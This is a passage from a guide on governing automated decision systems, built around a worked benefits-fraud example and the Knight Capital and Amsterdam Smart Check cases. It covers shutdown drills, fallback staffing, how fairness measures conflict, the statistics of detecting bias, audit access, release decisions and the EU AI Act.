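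Unfair treatment doesn't meet the first condition. No instrument can measure the unfairness of a single flag, so a monitor has no threshold for stepping in. The benefits office can count flags by district and have the software stop automatically if one district's share doubles. But the share may double because a fraud ring moved there, and it may stay steady while the model flags the wrong people in every district. The backup is doubtful too, since staff who select applications by hand have their own prejudices. An automatic count is useful as an alarm, but people have to decide what the alarm means. For wrongful flags, the office still needs overseers who pass the test in Step 4, or a version that makes significantly fewer such errors than the alternative.

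### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because it could not stop its own software for 45 minutes. The software followed fixed instructions rather than learning for itself, and Knight had stopped using some of those instructions nine years earlier. The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

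Knight had written new code for a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, and that function was still on the eighth server. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that kept count without retesting the function.

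When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. It sent out millions of orders, resulting in four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted stock and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

From about 8 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where each one came from.

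Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair it while it was still trading. Of the four actions, they needed to shut down, but in one attempt they returned to an earlier version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because the old function was also on those servers and began sending orders.

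A barrier would have suited this failure well. The limit was a sum of money, Knight's own computers recorded every trade, and the backup was to stop sending orders. At the average rate at which its positions grew, Knight would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second, too fast for a person to react but not for an automatic block. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but it hadn't connected one to this program.

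Stock exchanges use the same idea for the whole market. US rules set three levels of "circuit breaker" that halt trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough. Everyone can see the index, and markets can cope with a halt because they close every night. But the limit has to be on something that the failure changes, so a market-wide halt is a poor defence against a case like Knight's. Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in nearly equal amounts, so the index could have stayed roughly level while the firm ruined itself.

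### Keeping the fallback usable

Knight could have stopped trading for a day and lost far less money than it did. Many organisations would find stopping harder because they no longer have another way to do the work.

Suppose a benefits office had six people who chose which applications to investigate before it bought a model to do this. Three years later, two have retired and three have moved to other jobs. The checklist they used refers to a form that no longer exists. The office can still switch the model off in a minute, but then nobody will screen the 10,000 applications that arrive that month. When the first signs of a bad update appear, the head of casework will probably wait for more evidence, and some honest applicants will lose a payment in the meantime.

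An office can become this dependent without anyone deciding that it should. A manager who closes an idle team saves money every month, and the loss becomes clear only when the office needs the team again. The remaining staff also lose the skill through lack of practice, as overseers do. Sometimes only the supplier's engineers can restore an old version, and the contract doesn't say how soon they must do it. An assessor should therefore ask for the names of the people who would do the work if it were needed tomorrow, and when each of them last did it.

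The fallback also has to work well enough. At 20 working days a month, the office receives 500 applications a day. If a trained person needs two minutes to check each one against a checklist, that is nearly 17 hours of work, or three people screening for six hours each. The model flags 20 applications a day, of which 14 are right and six wrong. Suppose only four in ten flags raised by hand are right. If staff flagged 20 applications a day, they would wrongly flag 12 honest applicants, twice as many as the model does. The office therefore limits staff to ten flags a day, which keeps the number of wrong flags at six but finds only four frauds instead of 14. The head of casework should know, before she has to decide on a shutdown, that the office will miss ten more frauds a day without the model.

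### A drill for the benefits office

The office writes down in advance what will trigger a stop. If the share of flags that caseworkers reject rises by 20 percentage points in a week, the person on duty stops new flags, even if no one knows the cause.

In the drill, staff pretend that the current version, which has been running for 20 working days, has a serious fault.

| Task | Target | Result of the first drill | What the office changes |
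|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new flags | 30 minutes | 3 hours: only the head of casework could order it, and she was travelling | Two deputies get the same authority |
| Screen 500 applications by hand | One working day, with three people | 310 screened: two of the three had never used the checklist | Each of them now screens by hand one day a month |
| Restore the last approved version | One working day | 6 hours | Nothing |
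| List every application that the faulty version scored | 2 hours | 1 hour | Nothing |

The trained screener got through 180 applications and the other two managed 65 each. On paper, the office had three people for the job.

The office also has to deal with the 400 applications that the faulty version has already flagged. Caseworkers have cleared 80, confirmed the flags on 220, and not yet opened the other 100. Reviewing the 220 again would take 110 hours, more than half of the caseworkers' monthly total. The oldest flags are four weeks old, and honest applicants start to miss payments at that point. The office therefore lifts the hold on all 320 uncleared applications first and reviews the 220 afterwards, oldest first. Some fraudulent applicants will receive money that the office may never recover, but a delay is likely to hurt an honest family that can't pay its rent more than the lost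 money hurts the office.

The restored version then scores all of the month's applications again. For the 100 unopened files, the new result replaces the old one. The faulty version may also have missed frauds, so investigators get a list of the applications it passed but the restored version flagged. Finally, the office writes to everyone whose payment it wrongly stopped and pays what it owes them.

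A careless drill can cause damage. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery plans and then accidentally used the test data for real trading on Monday. It lost nearly $7.5 million. The benefits office avoids this by leaving the model in service during most drills. Staff screen the same day's applications by hand, but their choices don't affect anyone's payment. Investigators check a sample of those choices, so the office also learns whether four in ten is still realistic.

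The office holds a drill before the first release, twice a year after that, and whenever it changes the form or loses a trained screener. Once a year it actually switches the model off for a day, because that is the only way to find out, for example, that the program that prints payment letters stops working when an application has no fraud score.

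## Step 6: Test the system against ethical standards, and again after each change

The benefits office can stop its model quickly, but its written trigger for doing so is a jump in the share of flags that caseworkers reject. A model can treat one group of applicants worse than another for years without setting off that trigger. To detect this, someone has to define what would count as unfair, and then the office has to compare groups over many applications.

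### From a value to a test

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out a method for this with four levels. A value is a general concern, a criterion defines when the value is fulfilled or violated, an indicator is a sign of whether the criterion is met, and an observable is what people count or grade. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, which had co-published the Algo.Rules a year earlier, led the group with VDE, a German association for electrical engineering.

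| Level | Question | The benefits office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What do we care about? | Fairness between groups of applicants |
| Criterion | What would violate it? | One group carries clearly more wrongful suspicion than another |
| Indicator | What would show that? | The share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flags |
| Observable | What do we count, and what is acceptable? | Wrong flags and applications in each group, with a gap of less than half a percentage point |

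No row follows logically from the one above it, so each needs its own value judgement. In the group's example, everyone wants a lake to have good water, but people who drink from it want less phosphate in it than people who fish there. At the office, someone could accept the criterion and still prefer a different indicator, such as the share of flags in each group that turn out to be wrong. An analyst who picks an indicator because the figures are easy to get has therefore made an ethical decision, perhaps without noticing.

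The group lists 18 indicators for justice, its broader term for fairness. Many concern how people build and run the system, such as whether anyone considered self-reinforcing processes (like the feedback loop in Step 1) and whether outsiders can access the data. The grades for reviewing input data range from regular review, to a single review, to none. A footnote limits periodic review to systems that keep adapting to daily data. That is too narrow, because a locked model can also become unfair when its applicants change.

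The group also proposes a label like the one for energy efficiency. HLRS, a computing centre in Stuttgart, describes it as a grade from A to G for each value. A single letter for justice would be convenient for buyers, but excellent paperwork could raise the grade enough to hide a large gap between groups. The group says that indicators cannot substitute for one another, so the office should report each result separately. It should also state which version of the model each result applies to.

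### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 100 have committed fraud, and in group B, 200 have, so the base rates are 10 and 20 per cent. In each group, the model flags 70 per cent of the fraudulent applicants and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 70 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 45 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
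| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 11.5% | 18% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of honest applicants | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 4.5% | 4% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39% | 22% |

The model seems fair in that an honest applicant is equally likely to be flagged in either group. But a flag in group A is much more likely to be a mistake, and people in group B are much more likely to be flagged overall. To make flags equally reliable in both groups while still catching 140 frauds in group B, the model would have to flag 90 honest people there instead of 40. Honest people in group B would then be more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group A.

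No cleverer model can avoid this unless it stops making mistakes. Let *b* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of frauds that the model flags, and *f* the share of honest applicants that it flags. The share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − *b*)*f* / ((1 − *b*)*f* + *bt*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, this share differs too, unless *f* is zero or the model catches no fraud. The share of applicants flagged, *f* + *b*(*t* − *f*), also differs unless *t* = *f*. In that case the model flags honest and fraudulent people equally often, so it is useless.

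The AI Ethics Impact Group seems to have overlooked this. Its best grade for checking training data requires both demographic parity (equal shares flagged) and equality of odds (equal *t* and equal *f*). When groups have different base rates, a model can meet both requirements only if *t* equals *f*, which means its flags don't help predict the outcome.

Someone worried about honest applicants will look at their risk of being wrongly flagged, while a manager who pays for investigations will look at the share of flags that are wrong. The head of the benefits office should choose between these measures before she sees any results, and publish her reasons under her name. She should also say how far she trusts the base rates, which depend partly on where the office happened to look for fraud.

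### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care over fairness than most public bodies and still ended up without a usable model. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a system to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Several Dutch systems had gone badly wrong by then. In the worst case, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the result of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

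The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. It chose a type of model that shows how each piece of information affects the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

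A model can still be unfair without such data. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the example of a school whose model still rejects foreign applicants after the school removes nationality, because postcodes reveal much the same information. Smart Check's designers also avoided postcodes, but they tested the results as well.

They chose the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged as their main measure, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four measures.

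| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of the measures and better on the last. The size of the gap also depended on the measure. On the city's measure, which covers all applicants, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but among people who needed no investigation they were 1.7 times as likely. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When fewer people in a group need no investigation, wrong flags can be a moderate share of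 the whole group even though each of those people runs a high risk of being flagged.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch people and women, whereas the model had wrongly flagged more non-Dutch people and men.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more weight to non-Western applicants who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. On earlier applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. But the gap between the two groups in how reliable the flags were grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct.

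Perfect equality on every measure is mathematically impossible, but a system can still improve on several measures at once. If group B in the earlier example had 100 wrong flags, removing ten of them would narrow both the gap in risk and the gap in reliability. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it writes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

During development, the city consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, told the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a city website, the council thought it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter,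 the council said that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed the variables that worried the council and continued the project.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, whose flags were only advice. In *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official entry on Smart Check, the city said that one employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and another would make the final decision. It also claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

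The pilot did not confirm this. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the old process without being noticeably better at picking the right ones. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged more Dutch than non-Dutch people, and it was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man.

The city's account is milder. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the model's accuracy are hard to reconcile, and the journalists' is more detailed. The accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, as a proper comparison would have required.

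Both accounts could be right about bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was a realistic request on these invented rates.

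Hans de Zwart, a researcher advising the city, recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown a need for it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible alderman, stopped it in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The alderman's reason for stopping was that the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. No amount of testing can meet that standard, and the city went back to a caseworker process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping was still defensible, because the journalists' figures show no gain in accuracy to offset the risk. But if the city had first decided the largest gap it would accept, it could have worked out before the test that 1,600 applications were too few to test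 for it.

### How long the benefits office would need

The office uses the same main measure as Amsterdam. In the month when investigators checked all 400 flags, 120 were wrong. Of these, 88 were for applicants in a group of 8,000 (1.1 per cent of the group) and 32 were for applicants in a group of 2,000 (1.6 per cent). The gap is exactly half a percentage point, which the office regards as unacceptable.

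It could still be chance. With one month's data, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The office wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time if the groups are treated equally, and finds a real gap of this size 80 per cent of the time. The number of months of data it needs is

*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

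where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the monthly numbers of applicants, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 and 80 per cent. With 0.011, 0.016, 8,000 and 2,000, the answer is 2.9 months.

But the model retrains every month, so by the time the office has enough data to judge one version, two newer versions have followed it and a third is due. If the office judges each version on one month of data, it will miss a gap of this size more than six times in ten.

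The wait depends heavily on the size of the gap and the size of the smaller group. Each row below assumes a rate of 1.1 per cent for the larger group and a total of 10,000 applicants a month.

| Smaller group, applicants a month | Its rate of wrong flags | Gap, in percentage points | Months of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.1% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 1.35% | 0.25 | 10.1 |
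| 500 | 1.6% | 0.5 | 10.2 |

With monthly retraining, then, the office can reliably detect only a gap so large that one group is wrongly flagged almost twice as often as the other. Gaps are even harder to detect in small groups. De Zwart warned Amsterdam that a model could be fair to migrants and to women but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision leaves fewer people to count, so it takes longest to check the groups most likely to be overlooked.

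These figures assume that investigators check every flag, including those that caseworkers clear. If investigators check only the flags that caseworkers confirm, the rates count only people who face a needless investigation. If caseworkers catch 60 per cent of the wrong flags in both groups, those rates fall to 0.44 and 0.64 per cent, and the test takes 7.3 months.

When people test a system against a standard by counting, they must be able to finish judging each version before the next one replaces it, with enough time left to act on the result. If the system changes faster than that, it is uncontrollable in this respect, even if it has an excellent off switch and careful overseers. It may well be fair, but nobody can know, and under the burden of proof adopted earlier, the office has to show that it is.

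The first remedy is to slow the learning. The office can train a new version every three months instead of every month, and extend the parallel running in its change plan from one month to three. During those three months, investigators check every flag the new version raises, including those the old version also raises. By then, the office can judge the new version's fairness before its flags count against anyone. The drawback is that the office relies on an older model, which may miss a new kind of fraud for several months.

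The office could score old applications with a new version in an afternoon, which is a good way to reject a bad version early but a poor substitute for waiting to test it on current applicants. Amsterdam's reweighted model had also looked fair on old applications. The chosen measure makes rescoring easier, since the office only has to investigate the applications that the version flags. But the test would need about 29,000 applications that the model had never trained on, and the office trains on the last 12 months of findings.

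### Pooling versions and testing repeatedly

The office could keep retraining monthly and combine the results of three versions. That would give it enough data, but only to measure the three versions' average, which can hide one bad version, as in the earlier example of the hospital's scans. If one version disadvantaged one group and the next disadvantaged the other by as much, as roughly happened in Amsterdam, the average gap would be zero.

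Pooled figures show whether the office treated the groups unequally over the quarter. The office needs them when it reports to the public or considers compensation, but it can't use them to approve the version now in service.

Even very similar versions are risky to pool. Suppose two successive versions agree on 380 of their 400 flags. If the new version's other 20 flags all fall on honest people in the smaller group, they add one percentage point to that group's rate, twice the gap the office is looking for. It makes sense for investigators to look at those 20 first, which takes little time.

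Frequent testing creates a different problem because it produces more false alarms. A fair model has a 5 per cent chance of failing each test, so with 12 independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. If the office compares groups by sex, age, nationality, disability and parenthood every month, it runs 60 tests a year and should expect three false alarms. After three false alarms, staff will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

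The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. Dividing the 5 per cent threshold by 12 brings the yearly false-alarm risk for one comparison back to about 5 per cent, but lengthens the wait for enough data from 2.9 months to 5.1. Checking the figures each month as they accumulate also raises the risk of a false alarm, from 5 to about 11 per cent with three checks. The office does better to set a few comparisons and dates in advance and treat any other surprising result as a reason to read the files.

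It should also not treat the absence of an alarm as a pass, because a small test rarely raises one. A version should pass only if the data rule out a gap of half a percentage point or more against the smaller group. If the version treats both groups equally, this takes about 2.3 months of data, which fits the slower timetable.

### Standards that nobody can count

The office could have identical error rates in every group and still treat all its applicants badly. Dignity and the right to a reasoned decision are standards for how it treats each person, so they don't depend on comparing groups.

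Some of the Participation Council's objections were of this kind. Age may well predict errors in an application, but the council thought it wrong to use age either way. The City of Amsterdam handbook calls this procedural harm, meaning that a system relies on characteristics that should be irrelevant even if they are predictive. More accurate predictions would not resolve that objection. A fairness measure also cannot determine whether it is proportionate to score everyone's personal data when about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent.

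People have to judge such standards by reading cases, but they can follow a set procedure. To test the right to a reasoned decision, the office gives 50 randomly chosen letters to two readers, one of whom represents the applicants. The readers decide separately whether each letter states the fact in doubt, why it matters and what the applicant can send to settle it. "Our system gave your application a high score" fails, while "You reported one income, but the tax office has a record of two" passes. Even if all 50 letters pass, as many as 6 per cent of the office's letters could still be bad.

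An explainable model still needs this testing. Smart Check could show which data had raised a score, such as the number of addresses on file. That explains the flag, but it is hardly a reason to suspect someone who may just have moved house a lot. After an update, the new version may flag people on different grounds, so the readers need a fresh sample.

Dignity is even harder to test. Complaints are a poor guide because people who depend on a benefit may be afraid to complain. It is often more useful to turn the standard into a prohibition. For example, the office could forbid staff from making unannounced home visits based on a score alone. Anyone can check whether staff obey that rule, but people who have been through an investigation should help write it.

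### Who should evaluate

The training team can produce the monthly counts, but it shouldn't decide whether its own model passes. For tracing the sources of errors, the AI Ethics Impact Group ranks an independent institution highest, followed by an internal department and then the developers themselves. In many organisations, not even the developers check. Lighthouse Reports learned from Rotterdam that the city had never run code to check whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and from France's social security agency that the agency had never audited its model for bias.

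Outside auditors can do little without access to a system's code and documents. Lighthouse Reports had waited months or even years for these in earlier investigations, but Amsterdam handed them over immediately. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights organisation, used freedom of information law to ask the country's ten largest cities for their impact assessments of algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline.

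Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for each group. This protected the applicants and still allowed a detailed audit, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city couldn't reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, and some results for the reweighted model didn't match the city's earlier report.

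The journalists also spent eight months on their tests. A model that retrained monthly would have been eight versions further on by the time they finished. The benefits office should therefore give its auditors:

- every version it has released or rejected, in a form that still runs, with the training and test data that belonged to it
- a record of which version flagged each application, what the caseworker decided and what investigators found, including in random checks
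- a way to run their own tests on the records, either in a secure room or through staff whom they can watch
- the right to publish their findings without the office's permission.

To compare groups, an auditor also has to know who belongs to each one, and many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) presents a method that searches for bias without such data. Its test case is a simple set of rules that the Dutch student finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination. Such a search can show an auditor where to look, but people still have to work out who is in the group it finds and whether the difference in treatment is justified.

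The people affected should also take part in the evaluation. According to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a study of benefit recipients found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. The researchers recommend involving vulnerable groups while a system is still in development. In Amsterdam, such involvement led to real changes, but only in the details. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would have agreed to the project at all. The elected city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin.

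Applicants' representatives should therefore see the proposed fairness measure before the office adopts it, and then the results for each version. They should also be able to demand a new test without proving that the model has wronged anyone in particular. An applicant sees only her own flag, so she cannot prove that the model flags people like her too often.

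## Step 7: Decide whether to release, restrict, withhold or withdraw

The benefits office now has many results but no obvious answer. Its model finds plenty of fraud, and staff can stop the model. But caseworkers miss four in ten of its wrong flags, and one month of data shows a gap between two groups of applicants that may be due to chance. The head of casework can keep using the system as it is, restrict it to a narrower use, or withdraw it. If it weren't running yet, her options would be to release, restrict or withhold it.

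The assessor first separates the failures that rule out a use from those that a narrower use or slower learning might fix. She shouldn't combine the results into a single score, because a high catch rate doesn't make up for nobody being able to switch the system off when an update goes wrong.

### Which failures are absolute

Green argues that agencies should reject an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, is badly suited to the decision, or is untrustworthy, whatever oversight they propose. Self-learning systems can also have problems with human control. Any one of the first four rows of the table is enough to block a use that could do serious harm, however good the other results are.

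| What the assessor found | Can a narrower use or slower learning cure it? |
|---|---|
| The use would be wrong even if every output were correct | No |
| The supplier can change the system without notice and won't provide a locked version | No |
| Nobody can stop the system in time, or nobody can do the work without it | No. People first have to build a stop or a fallback and try it in a drill |
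| The system can change its own limits, tests or logs | No. Engineers first have to move these out of its reach |
| Overseers act too late | Sometimes, if engineers can slow the system or limit what it does |
| Overseers have too many cases | Usually, if the system produces fewer |
| Overseers miss one kind of error | Often, if the organisation keeps the system away from the cases where that error occurs |
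| New versions arrive before anyone has judged the old ones | Usually, if the organisation retrains less often or locks the system |

An absolute failure need not be permanent. An office without a fallback can train people and hold another drill. Until they pass it, better accuracy can't make up for the missing fallback, because the office needs the fallback when the system is no longer accurate.

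Narrowing also has a cost that is easy to forget. A restricted system is a new arrangement, with a different mix of errors and a different workload, so the old test results don't automatically apply to it. The decision therefore goes in this order:

1. If there is an absolute failure, withhold the system from that use, or withdraw it.
2. For each kind of serious error, check whether the current version meets one of the conditions of the rule: overseers catch enough of the errors, a barrier limits the damage, or the system makes significantly fewer of them than the best alternative.
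3. If it fails for some kind of error, look for a restriction that would cure the failure, then test the restricted system.
4. Compare what is left with the fallback and with a locked version. If it is no better than these, withhold it.
5. Record the version, the permitted use, the evidence, and the date on which the approval expires.

People tend to skip the fourth question, which is whether the system is still worth having once the team has cut it down enough to make it safe. By then the team has usually put a year of work into the system and is reluctant to ask it.

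### Who has to prove it, and who decides

Whoever wants to use the system has to show that it meets the conditions. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous on the day of the decision, the system doesn't start. Green would also require evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions, not just that people can correct it.

Stopping the model should require much less proof than starting it. At the benefits office, the person on duty can stop new flags on a suspicion, but nobody can start or restart the model alone. The training team, the supplier and the manager whose budget the model relieves may not approve it. The model stays off unless the head of casework and a representative of the applicants both sign. For the first release and any new use, the office also publishes its reasons and the elected council votes on them, following Green's proposal for public review.

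This gives the applicants' representative a veto, which she could use to block a good system. The office accepts that risk because a refusal is easy to reverse. The office can present the system again when it has new evidence, but the file must include the earlier refusals so that nobody can keep asking until the answer is yes.

### The benefits office decides

With one reader for each flag, 48 honest people a month face an investigation, and the office's limit is 20. The office could add a second caseworker to read only the flags the first confirms. If the two readers missed errors independently, the catch rate would rise from 60 to 84 per cent, leaving 19 wrong investigations. But the first reader confirms about 294 of the 400 flags, so the two would have to read 694 files. That would take 347 hours, and the office has 200.

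The office therefore raises the flagging score again, until the model flags only 220 applications a month. If 30 per cent of these flags are still wrong, there are 66 wrong flags. Two readers need about 191 hours, and 11 wrong investigations remain.

The figure of 11 is too low, because the readers will miss many of the same errors. At the 77 per cent catch rate from Step 4, 15 wrong investigations would remain, and 26 would remain if the second reader missed everything the first one missed. Second readers have to catch about a quarter of the errors that first readers miss to stay within the limit of 20.

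Nine or ten of the 15 people wrongly investigated each month would share an address with another household, because two readers together catch only 28 per cent of those errors. The total is under the limit, but the rule applies to each kind of serious error. So the office stops the model from flagging anyone at an address with a second registered household, and relies on random checks there. It slightly lowers the score needed for a flag, to keep the number of flags at 220. About seven wrong investigations a month should then remain.

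The table compares these arrangements with selection by hand. It assumes that four in ten hand-picked flags are right and that readers would do as well on them as on the model's flags under the last restriction.

| Arrangement | Flags a month | Reviewing hours | Wrong investigations | Frauds investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, one reader | 400 | 200 | 48 | 246 |
| Model, two readers | 400 | 347 | 28 | 217 |
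| Model, two readers, fewer flags | 220 | 191 | 15 | 119 |
| The same, without shared addresses | 220 | 187 | 7 | 119 |
| Selection by hand, two readers | 200 | 152 | 13 | 62 |

Under the restrictions, the office investigates fewer than half as many frauds as before, partly because two readers dismiss more correct flags than one would. With a single reader and the same restrictions, about 19 wrong investigations would remain, which is so close to the limit that the office would need a very large test to confirm that the number is within it.

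The restricted model is still better than selection by hand, which would find about half as many frauds, cause more wrong investigations and take another 333 hours of screening. This comparison assumes that staff pick correctly four times in ten. If the next drill showed that they now pick correctly seven times in ten, they would find 108 frauds with about seven wrong investigations, almost the same as the model. The office should then withhold the model, because tests, audits and drills would take up much of the screening time it saves.

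The office now tests these calculations. It first sets a limit of ten wrong investigations a month for each kind of error, then plants 60 wrong flags of each remaining kind and has two caseworkers read each file. They catch 57 of the errors from old income records and 46 of those from the misread question. At these rates, about eight honest people a month would face an investigation. Even if the catch rates were at the low end of their 95 per cent ranges, the total would be about 14, with no more than nine from either kind of error, so the restricted arrangement passes.

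Checking fairness takes longer. With fewer wrong flags, the model could pass the old limit of half a percentage point while wrongly flagging one group nearly twice as often as the other. The office therefore reduces the limit in proportion, to 0.275 points. For wrong-flag rates of 0.605 and 0.88 per cent, the formula in Step 6 gives 5.3 months of data. The office retrains twice a year and runs each new version in parallel for six months before using its flags, so each version is a year old when it leaves service.

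The current version hasn't passed this test, and in its one month of results the gap was exactly at the old limit. The office withdraws it, freezes it, and runs it in parallel for six months while staff select cases by hand. Based on the figures in the table, each month of waiting means 57 fewer frauds investigated and about six more wrong investigations.

The head of casework could rightly object that nobody has shown selection by hand to be fair either. Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to have biases of their own. Investigators therefore count the hand-picked flags by group as well. If the gap between groups is significantly larger in those flags than in the model's, the model meets the rule's third condition by comparison, and the office can bring it back early. Otherwise, it has to wait. An office with a worse fallback might reasonably set different limits, as long as it did so before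 seeing the data.

If the model passes, the approval covers one version, 220 flags a month, two readers, no shared addresses, and six months of service. When a caseworker is ill and only 160 hours are left, the limit falls to about 188 flags. Any of these events reopens the decision:

- a supplier's update, a new form or a proposed new use
- a month in which caseworkers catch too few of the planted errors
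- a fairness gap above the limit, or a credible complaint that the tests would not have detected
- a failed drill, or the loss of a trained screener
- evidence that staff or a locked version now do the job as well.

### What the law requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reads this as a standard of capability that an organisation can't meet merely by having someone present. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, placing a person between a system and the decision doesn't exempt the system from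 the high-risk class if that person can't overturn the output.

However, an overseer's capability is hard to inspect. A regulator can see that an office appointed and trained an overseer, but Bauer calls this a poor proxy for capability. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. A planted-error test like the one in Step 4 would give a regulator better evidence.

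Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't state what happens if it turns out to be impossible. A provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails the Act's requirements, so the Act implies a duty to withhold one that people cannot effectively oversee. Article 26 explicitly requires an organisation to suspend its use of a system, and to inform the provider and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Article 20 requires a provider that finds its system doesn't comply to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

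These articles don't bind anyone yet. The EU postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include public benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. A benefits office that kept using an uncontrollable model in the meantime wouldn't breach these articles, though the office is already subject to data protection and administrative law.

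US government agencies must stop using a "high-impact" AI system that doesn't meet the minimum practices in Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The practices include testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing, for instance where it would seriously impede critical work.

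This explicit duty to discontinue applies when required practices are missing, not when results are poor. An agency that trains its overseers and gives them the power to intervene may comply even if they catch few errors. Green makes this complaint about oversight policies in general. The memorandum also doesn't cover private companies.

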